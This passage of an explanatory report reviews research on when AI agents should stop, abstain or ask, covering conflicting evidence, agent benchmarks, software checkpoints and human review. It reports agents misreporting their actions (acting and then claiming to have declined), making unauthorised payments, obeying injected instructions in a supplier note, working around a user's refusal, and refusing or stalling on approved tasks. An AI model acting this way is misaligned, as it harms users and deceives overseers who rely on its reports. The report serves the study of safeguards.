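Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,293 claims and their documents, taken from existing datasets; 56% of the claims had a real conflict. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, their method found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other claims. For contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, it wrongly flagged 16%, although that figure comes from only 79 claims.

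As with other detectors, a larger share of the flags are false alarms when real conflicts are rare. If 5% of claims had a conflict, two in three flags would be correct, but at the false alarm rate for contentious questions, fewer than one in four would be.

Liu and colleagues also examined 50 labelling errors. In 28, the supposedly correct label was wrong or doubtful, often because the facts had changed since someone wrote it. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, such as an article that reports that cats can read human emotions and then concludes that they can't. Five came from confusion between people or things with similar names, and the remaining six were mistakes in inference.

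### Language models that choose a side

Detecting a conflict is of little use if the model that writes the answer does not take it into account. In *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, place or product that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not use facts learned in training to choose between the tables.

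The researchers then attributed the tables to different kinds of invented source and measured how the models' probabilities shifted. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

In another test, the models could also choose "Can't be answered", which was the right response when the two tables had no sources. The results table shows the average probability that some of the models gave this option.

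| Model | No sources named | Sources named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Twelve of the 13 models gave the option a probability below 50% in each condition, and seven gave it less than 4% in both. Larger models often did better, but OLMo-2 32B was an exception. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so newer models may abstain more.

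The models also made the same error as a naive vote. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models came to prefer it over a government table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When two different users shared a single table, the shift was six points. The models were responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but mostly did not restore their original preferences. Further training reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model.

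The form of a statement can also affect whether a model follows it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, gave models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical rule and asked for the result. When the answer matched one of the two, models followed the formal notation over plain language 87% of the time. No more than about 5% of any model's answers matched neither description. The prompts discouraged abstention by asking for a definite answer, but formal notation does not make a rule more likely to be the one the user intended.

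Copied evidence also appears in the answers of commercial search assistants. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had all passed a correctness check. A third of them cited several web pages that traced back to a single origin, so they appeared to have independent support when they had only one source.

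Zhao and colleagues built a judge that checks whether the cited pages have independent origins, whether the answer identifies any conflict between them, and whether it accounts for the sources' authority and dates. They used its verdicts to train a small model to write better answers from fixed search results. The share of answers that passed both the independence and conflict checks rose from 19% to 40%, as measured by a separate judge.

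### Suspend, or answer and report the conflict

Researchers disagree about what a system should do when it can't resolve a conflict. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues favour suspension in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2026). Their example is the question "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", which several leading models answered "Quasimodo", a character in a novel. Their method asks a model the question from several angles, such as history and literature, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If the difference is above a threshold, the model declines to give a definite answer and explains the conflict.

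That method looks for conflicts within a model's own knowledge. The same group's *Twin Worlds* (2026) tests whether supplied documents determine the answer. It replaces the names in the question and documents with invented ones, asks again, and checks whether the answer changes to match. If too few answers match, the system abstains. On a set of unanswerable or misleading passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time with a simple prompt and 70% of the time with this method. On ordinary questions that need facts from several documents, it abstained 0.3% of the time. The test doesn't show whether a conflict or something else caused the failure, so it gives a reviewer little help.

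In work first released in December 2025, Mishra and colleagues argue instead that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that answers with false confidence, because a properly limited answer is often possible. If one document reports a company's 2023 revenue and another its 2024 revenue, the system can give both figures with their dates. If experts disagree, it can describe the disagreement. It should refuse only when the documents can't support any answer.

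The 2012 figures support the objection to blanket refusal. A system that suspended its decision whenever websites disagreed would have withheld 83% of the stock items. Nearly half of those conflicts came from differences in definitions that a short note could have explained.

But reporting a conflict works only if the model does it reliably, and a prompt may not be enough to ensure that. Liu and colleagues gave three models contradictory documents on 100 contentious questions. In GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, 51% of the claims conflicted with at least one document, and instructions to give a balanced answer reduced this only to 50%. With the strongest instructions, the share for Qwen3-32B rose from 54% to 56%.

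Training may work better. Mishra and colleagues trained four models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. F1 scores for refusing the right questions were at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 after it. This is good evidence that models can learn when to refuse, but only in cases where the documents supported no answer. The result doesn't show that readers make better decisions when a system reports a conflict instead of suspending.

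The choice should depend on whether the output can contain both values, as a report can. If an airline lists a 6:15 departure and another website lists 6:45, a traveller who sees both times can arrive for the earlier one, and withholding both would leave her worse off. A loan officer's summary can likewise show $84,000 from the form and $44,000 from the tax record, with the date and definition of each.

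When records conflict, an irreversible action can follow only one of them. Suppose a company must send $10,000 to a supplier, its records show two different bank accounts, and it can't recover a misdirected payment. If a phone call costs $10, then under Chow's rule the company should pay without calling only if it is at least 1 − 10/10,000 = 99.9% sure of the account. The best truth-discovery method in the flight study was right 98.7% of the time on average, and at that rate the company would lose an average of $130 per payment. It should hold the payment and call the supplier on a number it has already verified.

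A decision can sometimes go ahead despite conflicting records. As with missing data, the system can run the decision once with each value. If the loan applicant's two recorded incomes were $84,000 and $100,000, the toy model's estimates would be 0.90 and 0.95, and the lender could approve the loan either way while noting the discrepancy. With her original two figures, only the estimate based on the higher income clears the 0.80 confidence threshold, so the lender should suspend the decision.

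It also matters which act the system suspends. If a benefits agency stops a claimant's payments because two records disagree, she may be unable to pay her rent, and a later correction may not undo the harm. The agency should hold back the debt notice or fraud finding and keep paying her while an investigator checks the payslips.

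## Running the triggers together in software agents (from 2023)

A *software agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a calendar, a bank account or a company database. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, a set of 144 test cases in which a well-meaning user leaves out something the agent needs to know. A second language model imitates the tools, so no real money moves. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report that the agents tested on ToolEmu made up missing inputs instead of asking for them, and that even the safest failed in 23.9% of cases.

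*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) ran the same cases on 12 later models. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With a standard prompt, the agent assumes the first address is correct. When the prompt says the agent may quit, it notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. It stops and asks only when the prompt lists the situations in which it must quit, such as when it needs more information to act safely.

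Across all cases, that list raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3. The commercial models gained 0.64, and the open-weight ones only about 0.15. Claude 4 Sonnet improved the most, from 1.01 to 2.22, by quitting 72% of the cases. ToolEmu can't show whether such an agent would also quit ordinary tasks, because every instruction in it is incomplete.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

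A lender's model makes one decision about each file, so the lender knows when to check it, but an agent may find a reason to stop halfway through a task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight before finding that there was no suitable seat. They reported the problem, but the traveller was left without a flight. If they had looked for the seat first, they could have stopped without harm.

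An agent should therefore do the reversible work first, and the system should run its checks immediately before any step that can't be undone. The system has to know which steps those are. Liu and colleagues (not the group behind ConflictScore) sort tools into *lookup* tools, which read data, *verify* tools, which test a condition, and *commit* tools, which change something. In their tests, 176 of the 541 tools are commit tools, so an agent could use the other two-thirds without a check. Designers can make some commit steps reversible, for example by having the agent save an email as a draft or move a file to the trash.

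A check on an irreversible step should also cover the steps before it, because the cause of the harm may lie there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing malicious instructions, copies raw invoice rows into a file, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary.

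The system keeps its own record of which data went into each file and checks it before letting an agent send anything out. If the record has gaps, the system reports the result as unknown and blocks the action. For one agent, this blocking cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The system also ties each approval to the exact action the person saw, so an agent can't get approval for one file and then send another.

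### AgentAbstain: 263 pairs of tasks

AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines to answer a question, but an agent can do damage before it gives any answer. Liu and colleagues released AgentAbstain in July 2026 to test whether agents hold back when they should. It has 263 tasks, each in two versions that differ in a single detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a task only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random would average at most 25%.

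For tasks that change something, a program searches the log for commit actions, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message amounts to a refusal. The score combines both results. For tasks that only ask for a report, the language model's judgment determines the score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the versions where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. They were no more likely to stop when the task would change something than when it only required a report.

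The table averages the published scores of all 17 models for each reason to stop.

| Reason to stop | When the agent can notice it | Average paired score |
|---|---|---|
| The tools can't do the job | Before it starts | 67% |
| A tool fails | During the task | 56% |
| A new risk emerges | During the task | 55% |
| A detail is missing | Before it starts | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | Before it starts | 39% |
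| The action is high-stakes | Before it starts | 36% |
| The instructions conflict | Before it starts | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | During the task | 28% |

Models scored lowest on the two kinds of contradiction. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which did best on conflicting evidence, scored only 40% on it. In one of those tasks, an agent had to confirm a set of health records in which two location readings, taken within ten minutes of each other, were about seven kilometres apart. Covering that distance would require a speed of about 42 kilometres an hour, which is impossible on foot. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all missed the problem. Some relied on a checking tool that compared only the times. Others assumed that the person was "likely in transit", which was possible by car, although nothing in the records showed that the person was in one.

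For the three reasons that emerge during a task, Liu and colleagues also identified when the evidence first appeared. In 74% of the failures, it had appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on. In 23% it never appeared, usually because the agent didn't look, and in 3% the agent acted too early to see it. They conclude that most of these agents were aware of the problem and failed to comply. That goes a little too far, because a tool's output can contain a conflict that the model doesn't recognise.

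When they should have stopped, the agents behaved in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, they took no harmful action and explained why.
- In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but gave no sign that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, they carried on as if nothing was wrong.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, they went ahead and then said that they had declined.

The last group is the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Of the should-stop tasks that involved changing something, 10.1% fell into this group for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models made an unauthorised transfer of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. An operator who reads only the agents' final messages would miss such cases, so the system also needs a log of what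 each agent did.

A stricter prompt helps models that act too readily. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to check every request for problems and to refuse or ask if it found any, its paired score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, higher than any model in the main ranking. But the same instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from about 59% to 51%, because the model refused many more tasks it should have carried out. The researchers wrote the prompt with the test's categories in mind, so it may help less elsewhere.

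Each model ran each task only once, so the results have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The test environments are also simpler than real ones, because nothing in them changes unless the agent changes it. The tests have no category for unfamiliar inputs, so the results mainly concern missing and contradictory information.

The published scores do not cover newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These may do better, but progress so far has been uneven. GPT-5.5 stopped correctly in 61% of the cases where it should have, down from 70% for GPT-5. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

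### A checkpoint outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that a prompt can't be the only safeguard, since later text can persuade a model to ignore it. In June 2026 they proposed a checkpoint in the software that connects the model to its tools. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the checkpoint runs three tests in order:

1. *Missing inputs.* Does the request include every field that the tool requires? "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" fails if the company has two employees called Sarah, and also because it gives no reason for the payment.
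2. *Unverified state.* Can the system confirm what the action depends on, or that the last action worked? After restarting a server, for example, the checkpoint asks for its status up to five times at half-second intervals.
3. *Missing approval.* Has the user approved this particular action? A search for words such as "yes" would miss "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed", so a separate language model makes this judgment.

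If a test fails, the checkpoint blocks the action, records the reason and sends the case to a suitable fallback. The agent may ask for the missing field, try one more limited check or hand the case to a person.

They tested the checkpoint with seven models on 144 simulated scenarios from personnel management and server maintenance. The right response was to stop in 120 scenarios, and in the other 24 the user had given everything needed, including approval. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous actions blocked, and the second is the share of approved actions completed without needless friction.

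| Model | No safety policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 87.5% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the checkpoint, all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and completed between 75% and 92% of approved ones. With only a policy in the prompt, GPT-4o blocked nearly as many hazardous actions but completed just one of the 24 approved actions. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

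In the checkpoint condition, the researchers also added a sentence to the prompt that told the model to go ahead if the user had already approved. They did not test that sentence without the checkpoint, so it could account for much of the recovery in usability, rather than the checkpoint.

The usability figures are also based on very few cases. If a model completes 22 of 24 approved actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 99%. The scenarios come from 24 originals with five paraphrases of each, which implies only four different situations in which the agent should have acted.

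Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call their results preliminary and list several limits. The two fields they tested may not represent law, finance or health care, where the person giving the order may not be the one entitled to approve it. Missing approval accounts for 45% of the hazardous scenarios, probably a larger share than in everyday use. The method also assumes that approval is explicit, but in some organisations it is informal or comes afterwards. Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool, which is manageable for a few tools but a serious burden for hundreds.

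They attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that stopped by themselves before trying to use a tool. If so, those cases did no harm, although they left no record for an auditor. More importantly, none of the three tests compares two sources with each other. A payment request would pass if every field was filled in, the payment system was working and the user had approved it, even if two records gave different account numbers.

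### Fixed checks and the model's own judgment

Fixed rules are easy to enforce but can't detect every problem, while a model may detect a problem and still carry on. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured detection and action separately. They gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text, and asked after each result whether it was useful. When the tool had failed, the agents labelled its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching. Even after five useless results in a row, they stopped and answered in at most 7% of cases, and otherwise usually went on searching until they ran out of steps.

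Writing the stopping rule into the prompt had at most a partial effect, and agents shown a running count of useless results did not act on it. Agents stopped reliably only when the surrounding software enforced the rule by removing every option except giving an answer. Only Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, partly stopped based on the evidence without being told to.

Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on each of 284 questions. Left alone, it answered only one of them. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right and 170 wrong. That is a large improvement for a quiz, but if the answer led to a payment, the software should hand the case to a person after the fifth useless result instead of forcing an answer.

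A model can also misjudge its situation at the detection stage, especially when it has been told what to expect. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that models told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The best arrangement is probably to use a model to detect problems that depend on meaning, and ordinary software to stop the agent. No fixed rule can list every way two documents might conflict, so a model has to look for conflicts. This should preferably be a separate model from the one doing the task, because the latter may already have dismissed the evidence. Ordinary software can check for blank fields, spending limits and forbidden actions without a model.

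### The false alarms of four triggers

Each additional trigger catches more problems but also adds false alarms. Suppose a system uses all four triggers, and each wrongly suspends 2% of good decisions. If they act independently, a good decision gets past all four with probability 0.98⁴, so the joint false alarm rate is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%.

If the four triggers fire independently, 776 out of 10,000 good decisions go to review. The worst case is only slightly higher, at 800, and would occur if no decision ever set off two triggers. The total would drop to 200 if all four triggers always suspended the same decisions. Real systems fall somewhere in between, because an unusual file is often incomplete as well.

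False alarms are a much bigger problem for an agent that runs the checks at every step. The table shows the share of good tasks that at least one false alarm would interrupt, assuming that the steps are independent too.

| False alarm rate of each trigger | Checked once per task | Checked at ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% |

This is another reason to put the checks before irreversible steps. If only one step in ten commits the user to anything, checking only those steps cuts the share of interrupted tasks from 55% to 7.8%.

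The number of reviews also has to fit the time reviewers have. In a study of reviewers by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33 seconds with the most effective display. At that speed, 776 reviews take just over seven hours, and probably longer, since a few slow decisions can raise the average well above the median. A reviewer with four hours a day could handle about 430. If 10,000 decisions arrive each day, the queue will grow by nearly 350 a day until someone adds reviewers, speeds up the reviews or changes the settings.

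The designer can work backwards from that capacity to set the false alarm rates. If no more than 430 good decisions out of 10,000 can go to review, each of the four triggers can have a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. The rates don't have to be equal. If contradictions do the most damage in a particular system, the trigger for contradictions could keep its 2% rate while the others have lower ones. Reviewers also need time for real problems, so the true limit on false alarms is somewhat lower.

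### Which check comes first

If any one trigger is enough to suspend a decision, the order of the checks doesn't affect which decisions are suspended, but it does affect how much computing the checks take and which reason the reviewer sees. Checks for blanks and conflicts should come before the confidence check, because they usually take little computing and a reviewer learns very little from a low confidence score if the real problem is a blank field.

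Stopping at the first problem can be inefficient, however. An applicant with a blank income, an expired document and two different addresses would get three separate letters. It is better to run all the quick checks first and ask about every problem at once. The system should repeat the checks when the reply arrives, because a newly supplied income may contradict the tax record.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes three stages for deciding whether an agent may take an action. The system first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and a person decides whatever is left. The prohibitions must come before the permissions. Otherwise, the system would approve sending the raw invoices under a general permission to send files to the auditor before it reached the rule against sending them.

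The permissions can also save a lot of reviewing. If 60% of an agent's actions were low-risk and reversible, and the system allowed them without review, the 776 false alarms would fall to about 310. This depends on classifying the actions correctly, since an irreversible action labelled as low-risk would get no review.

The agent should ask for approval last, as in the checkpoint. If the user approved Sarah's bonus before anyone had established which Sarah was meant, the agent would have permission to make a payment without knowing whom to pay.

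### How well people review flagged actions

Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about whether to let an agent proceed. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
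| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers shown a familiar kind of prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved considerably fewer when given more information. The benefit of arranging that information around the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two displays runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

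Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the triggers catch all of them but also suspend 769 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If reviewers did as well as they did with the best display, they would stop 76 of the harmful actions, let 24 through and refuse 109 harmless ones. With the short description, they would stop only 45 harmful actions and refuse 64 harmless ones. In both cases they would refuse more harmless actions than they stopped harmful ones, so review is worthwhile only if letting a harmful action through does a good deal more damage than refusing a harmless one.

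Real reviewers might do worse than this, because people who mostly see harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, but here fewer than one in eight would be. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

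Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

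The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules let through 148 of 245 unwanted actions (60%), compared with about 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so most rules still led to a prompt. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions when asked. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. It does show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful with those that remain.

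Frequent approval isn't good evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work. A system that learned from those approvals to ask less often could treat fatigue as permission. The study recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people can give more attention to irreversible ones. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and they couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limits they had set. The system therefore needs to record what the person refused and block other routes to the same result.
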